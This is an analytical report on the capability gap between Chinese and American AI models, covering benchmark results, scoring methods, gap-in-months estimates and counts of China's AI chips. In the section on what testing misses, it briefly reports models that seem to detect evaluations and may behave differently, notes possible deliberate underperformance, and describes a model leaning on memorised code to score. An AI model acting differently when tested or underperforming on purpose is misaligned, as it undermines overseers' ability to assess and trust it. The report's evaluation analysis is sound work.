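| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Held out | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
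| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Public | 99 | 94 | 96 |

On the science and mathematics tests and SWE-Bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, V4 is on average four points behind GPT-5.5 and slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. The other three tests are PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language; ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles; and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult security exercises. On these, V4 is on average 35 points behind GPT-5.5 and 16 behind Opus 4.6. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the security exercises and estimated the full score statistically, so V4's 32% on that test is less certain than it looks.

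The mathematics tests are now too easy to distinguish strong models, so near-equal scores on them don't show that two models are equally capable. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, about the difference between V4 and GPT-5.5.

CAISI's standard errors show which differences are solid. On PortBench, V4 scored 43.8 with a standard error of 5.4, and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0 with a standard error of 2.6. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of

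√(5.4² + 2.6²) ≈ 6.0,

and a 95% interval of roughly 34 ± 12 points, or 22 to 46. The same calculation for GPQA-Diamond gives a difference of between 0 and 10 points, which is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at all.

DeepSeek's technical report is more favorable to V4. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, whereas on CAISI's suite it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI obtained the same GPQA-Diamond score as DeepSeek, so the disagreement is mainly about which tests to count. DeepSeek could have reached its result without reporting anything false.

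Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When CAISI tested the models on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Self-reported scores are best read as a list of what a model does well.

Chinese models may do badly on held-out tests partly because their developers trained them on the public ones. However, V4's largest deficit to GPT-5.5 was on the cyber benchmark, which is public. The models may also be weaker at tasks with many steps in a row. PortBench and the cyber exercises involve such tasks, while the science and mathematics questions do not. To separate the two explanations, a tester could write new questions that closely match an old public set in subject and difficulty. A lower score on the new questions would point to memorisation.

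### Objections to CAISI's design

Outsiders can't check PortBench because CAISI, which wrote it, keeps the questions private and has described it in only a few sentences. A held-out test has to stay secret to be useful, so this problem has no complete solution, though CAISI could let a trusted outside group audit the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is independent of the government, wrote the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and V4 trails by about as much on those as on PortBench. Anyone with enough hardware can also rerun V4 on the seven public benchmarks.

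The held-out tests may be less secret from American companies than from Chinese ones. CAISI ran DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on servers it controlled, but it used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it had to send its questions to outside servers. ARC-AGI-2's test set is similarly only "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen the tasks. No public evidence suggests that any company trained on these questions, and contracts with business customers commonly forbid it.

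CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which administers the controls on chip exports to China and therefore has an interest in how large the gap appears. CAISI committed to its suite before seeing the results, which prevents it from dropping tests that Chinese models pass, though a dated public list of the tests would be more convincing than an evaluator's word. The commitment also doesn't show that the suite was neutral to begin with. The choice of domains affects the overall score because CAISI gives all five equal weight. For V4, one set of abstract puzzles counted as much as three mathematics competitions.

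The three tests on which V4 did worst were not among the eight in CAISI's December 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking, but those earlier results showed the same pattern. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, against 89.8% for GPT-5, and only 40.0% on the security benchmark Cybench, against 73.5%. This makes it less likely that CAISI added the three tests to make China look weak. CAISI has also reported results that favour China, including that V4 was often cheaper to run than a comparable American model.

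Evidence from other testers is mixed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that V4 did about as well on 70 short security tasks as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. V4 was further behind on a longer simulated attack, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an American model that was seven months older and had not led the field even when it was new. Britain is an American ally, but its institute wrote different tasks and still found V4 behind.

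A public index gives a much smaller gap. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matched each open model to the earliest closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, and found V4 only 2.2 months behind. Private tests don't always favour American models either. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on an unpublished set of ten security scenarios, though ten is a small sample.

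CAISI's cost comparison is the weakest part of its evaluation. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the comparison because CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. The comparison is useful to a buyer who wants the cheapest model of roughly V4's quality, but it doesn't show how much someone would save by switching from a more expensive American model. UK AISI compared V4 with a more expensive one, Opus 4.5. On tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as V4 ($12.50 per task versus $0.28).

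Findings about cost also go out of date quickly. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones on cost as well as performance.

### Kimi K3 and a wide margin of error

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The two agencies ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

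On ExploitBench, a public security benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most capable models reached the benchmark's highest level on an average of 20 of its 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. The agencies also used a 32-step task on a simulated company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 to step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. The American scores therefore reflect more capability than those companies' ordinary customers get.

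ExploitBench is also the only benchmark used for Kimi K3's overall cyber score, so that score has a wide margin of error. All of ExploitBench's tasks involve the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model that was unusually good or bad at tasks involving that engine would get a misleading overall score.

That score excludes the network results. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders, so even a precise rate wouldn't apply to a well-guarded company.

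A published margin of error usually doesn't account for differences in test set-up. Two weeks before the joint assessment, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9, so a score of 24% would be unlikely by chance alone. Small differences between scores in two reports may therefore not reflect a difference in capability, even when both reports come from the same evaluator.

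### GLM-5.3 and five testers

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has had more outside testing than most Chinese models. Z.ai's own description, *GLM-5.3*, says the model more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks for exploiting software flaws. A separate evaluation that Japan's AI Safety Institute published on 30 October supported this claim, also finding more than twice the earlier model's ability, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

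Comparisons with American models varied more. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports three. CAISI's parent agency estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind on cyber skills. Anthropic found that the model succeeded in 12% of attempts on one test, against 14% for the company's own Mythos. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a non-identical assessment.

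These findings may conflict less than they seem to. The Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), dates Mythos Preview to about five months before the study's publication in September. If that was the version with the 14% result, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched a model about four months older than itself, which fits the government's estimate. Anthropic wants stricter rules for such models, so it has a reason to stress how capable GLM-5.3 is.

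GLM-5.3 is also strong outside security. It ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense*.

### What testing misses

Testers can fail to bring out a model's full ability, a problem known as poor elicitation. UK AISI thinks its results slightly understate the ability of open-weight models because it did not specially tune its set-up for them. One check is to raise the token budget and see whether the ranking changes. When the institute raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, on a larger set of tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same American ones. Users can also train an open-weight model further for a particular job, so a test on release day may underestimate what it will be able to do a year later.

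Contamination inflates a model's score when its training data included the test's questions or answers. The firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws it had planted in open-source code, then reviewed the transcripts. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some of those runs, the model had already found the flaw and the remembered code only supported it, so not all of these successes were false. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, since the code is already in the weights. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so contamination inflates American scores too, and it distorts a comparison only if one side benefits more.

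Developers can also optimise for popular tests without seeing the questions, by training on similar tasks. In *GLM-5.3* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. He thinks Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because its rankings affect its share price, but he considers its published scores genuine. The more likely result is a model that is excellent at coding but weaker elsewhere.

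Changing the tests can expose this kind of tuning. On 26 October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). By November the gap had grown to 18 points, partly because of new American models. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models also did slightly worse on the benchmarks Artificial Analysis had added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

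Some models behave differently when they appear to detect a test. Fangcun, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 safety evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in November that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave. Test detection is a bigger problem for judging safety than capability, although a model could in principle also perform below its ability on a capability test.

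The procedure is much less useful when a company doesn't publish the weights. In August, Alibaba said it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top series. Three months later it offered Qwen4-Max Preview only by monthly subscription, and OhmyNews found no published benchmark scores, parameter count or plan to release the weights. A tester can still subscribe and ask questions, but can't copy the model's settings exactly or hide the questions from Alibaba. It helps to record the date of every run and repeat a small fixed set of questions each week, because a sudden change in the answers suggests the company has changed the model.

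Government rules could restrict releases too. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that the draft would automatically approve open-source technologies, so most of this evidence would probably remain available for now.

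## Turning test scores into a gap in months

A legislator who asked for a gap in months can't get one directly from nine separate percentages for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An analyst has to combine each model's scores into one number and then find when American models first reached the same number. Both steps involve choices. One writer calculated gaps ranging from about one month to eleven for a single Chinese model, Kimi K3.

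### One number for each model

Item response theory (IRT) comes from the design of exams. It estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together, so an examiner can compare students who sat different papers. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

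p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model succeeds half the time. The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here the odds equal e to the power θ − δ, so adding a fixed amount to a model's ability multiplies its odds by the same factor on every task. A computer adjusts θ for every model and δ for every task until the formula fits the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible. A model doesn't need to have taken every test, so CAISI could estimate V4's full score on the security exercises from its results on some of them.

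CAISI then stretches ability into points. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 sets 400 points equal to a tenfold increase in the odds, so one point raises the odds by about 0.6%. The May evaluation of V4 gives the rule as 200 points for a threefold increase, which is a rounded version of the same scale (the square root of 10 is about 3.16). GPT-5.5 had 1260 points in May and V4 had 800, a difference of 460. The ratio between their odds of solving a given task is therefore

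3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5 by the rounded rule, or 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 by the exact one.

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the difference is between about 420 and 500 points, and the ratio is between about 11 and 18.

A ratio of 14 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times V4's, not that it solves 14 times as many tasks. If V4 solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 93% of the time. If V4 solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 60% of the time. The ratio applies to single tasks, not to the total score on a benchmark. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the total scores were 79% and 46%, so the odds differ by a factor of only 4.4. One reason is that benchmarks contain some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that neither can solve, which brings the total scores closer together.

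The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a related formula with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability needed to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. Because the slopes differ, a point on this index doesn't correspond to a fixed change in odds. It is easier to understand as time. Epoch AI fits a line through the 13 models that set records from September 2024 to June 2026 and finds that the frontier rose 14 points a year, so one point is about 26 days of progress.

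Neither scale has a natural zero. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. CAISI's score of 800 and Epoch AI's score of 149 for the same DeepSeek model can't be compared directly, but the dates each scale implies can be.

Both scales also assume that one number can describe a model. V4's overall score combines its strength in mathematics with its weakness in security, so it depends on the weight CAISI gives each.

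### Why a percentage can shrink while the lag stays the same

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. On a test with a maximum score, a percentage gap can shrink almost to nothing while the follower stays just as many months behind, so the many readers who concluded that the race was nearly level may have been wrong.

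Suppose the leading country gains 400 CAISI points every eight months, the follower is always eight months behind, and both take a test whose tasks are all equally hard.

| Date | Leader's score | Follower's score | Difference in points | Follower's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 9% | 41 | 82% |
| 8 months later | 91% | 50% | 41 | 45% |
| 16 months later | 99% | 91% | 8 | 8% |
| 24 months later | 99.9% | 99% | 1 | 1% |

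The shortfall shrinks from 82% to 1% because the leader runs out of questions to get right. A reader who saw only the last column would think the follower had caught up.

Stanford's figure is flawed in a different way, because it depends on the arbitrary starting point of a rating scale. People compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the models are rated from those votes. The top models are rated at about 1,500, so a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred, so with a 40-point lead, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. If the ratings had started 1,000 points lower, the same 40 points would have been a lead of 8%. The votes are evidence that ordinary users noticed little difference, but the percentage adds nothing to that evidence.

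An analyst who has only scores on a bounded test can partly correct for the ceiling by converting them to log-odds. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used this method to translate the Artificial Analysis index, which runs from 0 to 100, into ECI points. The conversion cut the average error by 37% compared with a straight-line fit.

### Looking back and looking forward

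A gap in months can be measured backward, as the time since the leader had the follower's present ability, or forward, as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. If the leader is D points ahead and gains L points per year while the follower gains F, the backward gap is D/L years and the forward gap is D/F years. With a 6-point lead and gains of 14 and 10 points per year, the gaps are 5.1 and 7.2 months.

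Analysts usually report the backward gap because it needs no forecast. It still needs a rule, since labs release models every few weeks or months and two models hardly ever have the same score. scaling01 describes three options:

- Take the date of the next American model above the Chinese one. This gives the shortest gap, because American labs may have been able to reach the Chinese score somewhat earlier.
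- Take the date of the next American model below it, which gives the longest.
- Fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines.

The question drafted for the legislator uses the first rule, since it refers to the first American model to score "at least as high". scaling01 prefers trend lines, which treat both countries alike and don't depend on a single lucky release. But a trend line can hide a real change of pace, and its result depends on which models the analyst includes.

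Past forward gaps are now known because Chinese models have closed them. The gaps below are calculated from Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, leaving out two American records that barely improved on the one before.

| American record | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
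| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None by 1 September | | More than 5.9 |

Part of the apparent fall in the numbers arises because a record from early 2026 has a final number only if a Chinese lab matched it quickly. Records that take longer to match don't have one yet. Most of the scores also have margins of error of two or three points, so several rows might name the wrong model.

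### Kimi K3, from one month to eleven

Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3 suggested no gap, but counting wins on the benchmarks it published can't establish general ability. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks. It beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and scaling01 found no tests of security, biology, long documents or serious mathematics.

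scaling01 then calculated the gap on two broader indices, using scores from the first days after the release on 16 July.

| Way of measuring | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Next American model above | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Next American model below | 1.6 months | 5.3 months |
| Point between the two | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Looking forward, to the level of Mythos Preview | | 8.6 to 11 months |

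The choice of index affects the estimated gap most. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and its compilers set the weights by hand without regard to how hard each test is. Kimi K3 was strong at those tasks, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that counts towards the ECI, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Labs also have a commercial reason to train towards the better-known index, as Interconnects argues in Z.ai's case. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems fair. A company choosing a programming assistant could reasonably care more about the 1.5-month gap on that index than the five-month gap on the ECI.

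On both indices, trend lines give a longer gap than neighbouring models do. Kimi K3 was a big step up from earlier Chinese models, and a line fitted to all of China's record-setting models reflects only part of that step. If later Chinese models stay above that line, the shorter estimates will have been more accurate.

The forward figures are higher for three reasons. First, China's fitted line rises more slowly than America's. Second, the target is higher, because scaling01 asks when China will reach Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched for selected partners on 7 April. Anthropic published only its own version of the ECI for that model, so the target score of 161 is itself a conversion, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. Third, scaling01 counts from 7 April rather than from Kimi K3's release in July. The line for China as a whole reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, which is 11 months after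 Mythos Preview but less than eight after Kimi K3. Moonshot's own line reaches it on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview and 5.3 after Kimi K3. Comparing "eleven months" with "five months" without giving the starting dates therefore exaggerates the difference.

Early scores can also change. scaling01's conversion from the Artificial Analysis index predicted an ECI of 158.3 for Kimi K3, while a calculation from the first few benchmarks gave 155.5, the figure used for the table. By September, Epoch AI's score was 157.3. Kimi K3 was still between the same two American models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range stayed at 4.4 to 5.3 months, but the estimate within it moved to 4.9 months.

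However, that bracket is much too narrow to serve as a margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The first American model to reach 154.7 was GPT-5.2 Pro, 7.1 months before Kimi K3, and the first to reach 159.7 was GPT-5.5 Pro, 2.8 months before. "About five months, probably between three and seven" is a fair summary of the gap on the index the day Kimi K3 was released, though that range still leaves out the uncertainty in the American scores.

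### The published estimates side by side

The best-known estimates differ in which models they compare as well as in how.

| Source | Gap | Date | Models | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Data from 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American model on each day | ECI, with scores within one point counted as equal |
| Epoch AI | 4 months on average | May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026, from any country | ECI |
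| CAISI | About 8 months | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | IRT on 16 benchmarks in five domains |
| CAISI | About 6 months | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.2 | IRT on 15 benchmarks |
| UK AISI | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | Security tasks only |
| scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | ECI, neighbouring models |
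| Stanford | 2.7% | March 2026 | Best American and best Chinese model | Votes by users |

CAISI's eight-month estimate and the shorter ECI figures for 2026 conflict less than they appear to. On the ECI, the first American model to match DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, released 8.5 months before it, which is close to CAISI's figure. But Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scored higher on the index, and its gap was 5.0 months. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, though many reports of the eight-month figure presented this as a broader claim.

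Epoch AI's seven-month average also includes the days between releases, when the gap grows by a day every day. On 15 July 2026, China's best model on the index was Qwen3.7-Max, and the gap by Epoch AI's method was 7.1 months. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the gap dropped to 4.4 months. Analysts who measure only on release days, as scaling01 and CAISI did, record the gap for each model at its smallest. The 14-month maximum was the gap behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

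The four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. For most of the period the two comparisons were nearly the same, because the best open models were Chinese and the best closed ones were American. They differed between May and July 2026, when the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max, whose weights Alibaba did not release.

The four-month estimate also doesn't fit well with the gap in points. Epoch AI gives the same gap as 8 points, which it compares to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those models came out more than eight months apart, and at 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. A rule that treats near-ties as matches shortens the lag in months without changing the gap in points, which may explain some of the mismatch. Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison had a similar problem, pairing three months with 7 points. Until someone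 explains the mismatch, four months is probably best read as the low end for general ability.

UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which is four months older, on 70 short security tasks, but on simulated networks it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute gives less weight to the second result because it rests on fewer scenarios. The institute also can't tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a gap of 5.7 months, which the safety research firm Lyptus Research found with a third method. Lyptus measured how long human experts need for tasks that a model completes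 in half of its attempts. That length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so a gap of 5.7 months means an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

The estimated gap can vary widely with the measure used, even for a single model. GLM-5.2 was about two months behind or less by Z.ai's account of its coding, 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index as yaroslavvb calculated it, about four on CAISI's security tests, six on CAISI's overall scale, and 6.9 on the ECI.

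### Models that outsiders can't test

All of these figures use the dates on which companies released their models. A slowdown would have to take account of when the labs had them. To get from one to the other, an analyst adds the time for which the American lab held its model back and subtracts the time for which the Chinese lab did:

gap at completion = gap at release + American delay − Chinese delay.

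In one American case, the delay between a lab reaching a capability level and customers being able to buy a model at that level is known fairly well. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its partners did, though scaling01 cautions that this may not have been the same version. The first model on general sale with a similar ECI was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. The delay was therefore about two months, which happens to match the adjustment that ChinaTalk proposed.

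Adding two months to every estimate on that basis would be wrong, because a backward gap depends on the delay for the American model that the Chinese model has just matched. For Kimi K3 that was GPT-5.3 Codex or GPT-5.4 Pro, not Mythos Preview, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delay was for either model. If it was between one and four months, and Moonshot's was between zero and two, a release gap of 4.9 months becomes a gap of 3.9 to 8.9 months after adjusting for both delays. Those delays are assumptions, but the range shows that uncertainty about delays can matter as much as the test scores.

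Safety testing lengthens the American delay. scaling01 thinks that more thorough testing in the United States could add about a month to the true gap. Government action can also lengthen the delay. The American government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, one day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. That narrowed the gap between products on general sale but left the backward gap unchanged, because American models had passed GLM-5.2's level months earlier.

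Chinese labs hold models back as well. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. Customers could already use it through Z.ai's service, so an analyst who counted only open-weight models would have dated it too late. Reuters reported in November that Z.ai had also pushed back its release calendar for lack of advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware. But a lab that is short of chips may not have finished its model, in which case the late release reflects a real lag and the analyst shouldn't subtract anything for the delay.

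Published charts don't always treat unreleased models the same way. CAISI's May chart covers the most capable "publicly released" models. The July chart drops those words, and its results include Mythos Preview. The change doesn't affect GLM-5.2's six-month gap, since that model is far below Mythos Preview, but it may affect the American trend line and any forward gap read off it.

### Where the estimates stood at the end of 2026

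In Epoch AI's newest measurement, Barry found that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on a separate index for security skills. Closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier, in January or February 2026 if counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August. Epoch AI's general scores of 1 September don't include GLM-5.3, so they can't show whether it is equally far behind overall.

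In late November Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. That figure is a projection based on Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months, plus the expected effect of tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation. Both changes may take time to affect released models.

The Artificial Analysis index can't currently be used to estimate a gap in months comparable with the summer's. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on an earlier version of the index, which combined nine tests. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the revised set in November. The 13-point drop is more likely to come from the change in tests than from a worse model. To turn the American lead of 18 points into months, an analyst would need scores on the revised tests for American models from early 2026.

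That leaves the legislator's question about the gap on the ECI as of 30 November. The best Chinese model was probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was available by 26 October, but Epoch AI's September data doesn't include its ECI score, so the gap has to be worked out for each possible score. If it scored 158.5 or lower, the gap is 8.9 months, because the first American model at that level was GPT-5.4 Pro. If it scored above 158.5 and up to 161.7, the gap is 7.3 months, counted from the release of GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. From there up to 162.5 it is 5.7 months, counted from the release of Fable 5, and for higher scores it is shorter still. Moonshot had been gaining about 14 points a year, which would put Kimi K3.1 Pro near 161, so a gap of about seven months is most likely. That includes just over a month between 26 October and 30 November, which an analyst who measured the gap on release day would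 leave out.

Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. The estimates for released models agree, and most of the broad ones from 2026 put the gap between four and nine months. The legislator's second question is about models that had finished training by 30 November. For those, the same arithmetic with the assumed delays gives a gap of about six to eleven months, and no test could narrow that range.

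## Counting a country's AI chips

Outsiders cannot test a model that a lab has not released, but the lab needs chips to train it. A count of a country's chips therefore gives a rough limit on what its labs could be doing in private. Chips leave more public traces than unreleased models do, in Nvidia's and AMD's published accounts, prosecutors' indictments and customs offices' trade figures.

The analyst must first decide which chips count as the country's. A chip can count as Chinese because a Chinese company owns it, because it is in China, or because a Chinese company uses it. A chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia meets only the third condition. Published totals for China range from about 1 million to nearly 3 million H100 equivalents, largely because analysts choose differently among these definitions.

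### Four lines and a total

In April 2026 Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk used the widest definition and added up every chip that Chinese companies could use, wherever it was.

| Line | Central estimate, H100e | 90% interval | Main public records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Accounts and earnings calls of Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Indictments and investigative journalism |
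| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Chinese chipmakers' reports; analysts' estimates for Huawei |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Press reports of deals, tender documents |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the most certain part of the count. American rules banned sales of Nvidia's A100 to China in October 2022, so Nvidia designed slower models for that market, first the A800 and H800 and later the H20. Almost all of those went to Chinese buyers, so an analyst doesn't have to guess China's share of world sales. That guess is necessary for the A100, which Nvidia sold everywhere, and Zakaria's figure of 197,789 is much less certain than it looks. Most of these unit counts come from Epoch AI, which works from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and news stories, according to its *Introducing the AI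 Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

An H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100e, so the 1,495,352 that China bought by April 2025 come to

1,495,352 × 0.15 ≈ 224,000 H100e.

H20s are three-quarters of the legally imported chips but less than half of that line's H100e.

Huawei accounts for 78% of the domestic total, with 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. The next largest producer is Alibaba's chip company T-Head, whose 470,000 chips are equivalent to 70,500 H100s. Zakaria leaves out a few small makers that publish no specifications, and doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

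The 90% interval for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That would be right only if all four estimates were off in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the interval shrinks to roughly 2.2 to 4 million. The published range is therefore cautious if the range for each line is realistic, though the range for rented chips may not be.

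### The rented chips

Zakaria calls the rented line the most uncertain of the four, although the smuggling line has a wider interval relative to its size. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input many thousands of times and records the spread of the results. The inputs are the possible sizes of known clusters, such as Oracle and ByteDance's in Johor, Malaysia, and a multiplier for undiscovered deals. No public record establishes that multiplier. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

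*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) estimates that Chinese firms rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e, a range that shows how little is known. The lower bound is the amount indicated by journalists and company announcements. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing leaves about 16 million, subtracting what the American frontier labs use leaves about 11 million, and further reductions leave about 9 million. This is the most that Chinese firms could in principle have rented, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound. However, ChinaTalk's upper limit of 1.8 million rests on a guess about undiscovered deals, and King's work offers no evidence for that figure.

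The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to rent 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At about 2.5 H100e each, those chips come to 37,500 H100e, so the total on the rented line equals about 27 deals of that size. Some of the capacity in such contracts may not exist yet, because Chinese customers reserve it for five to seven years at a time.

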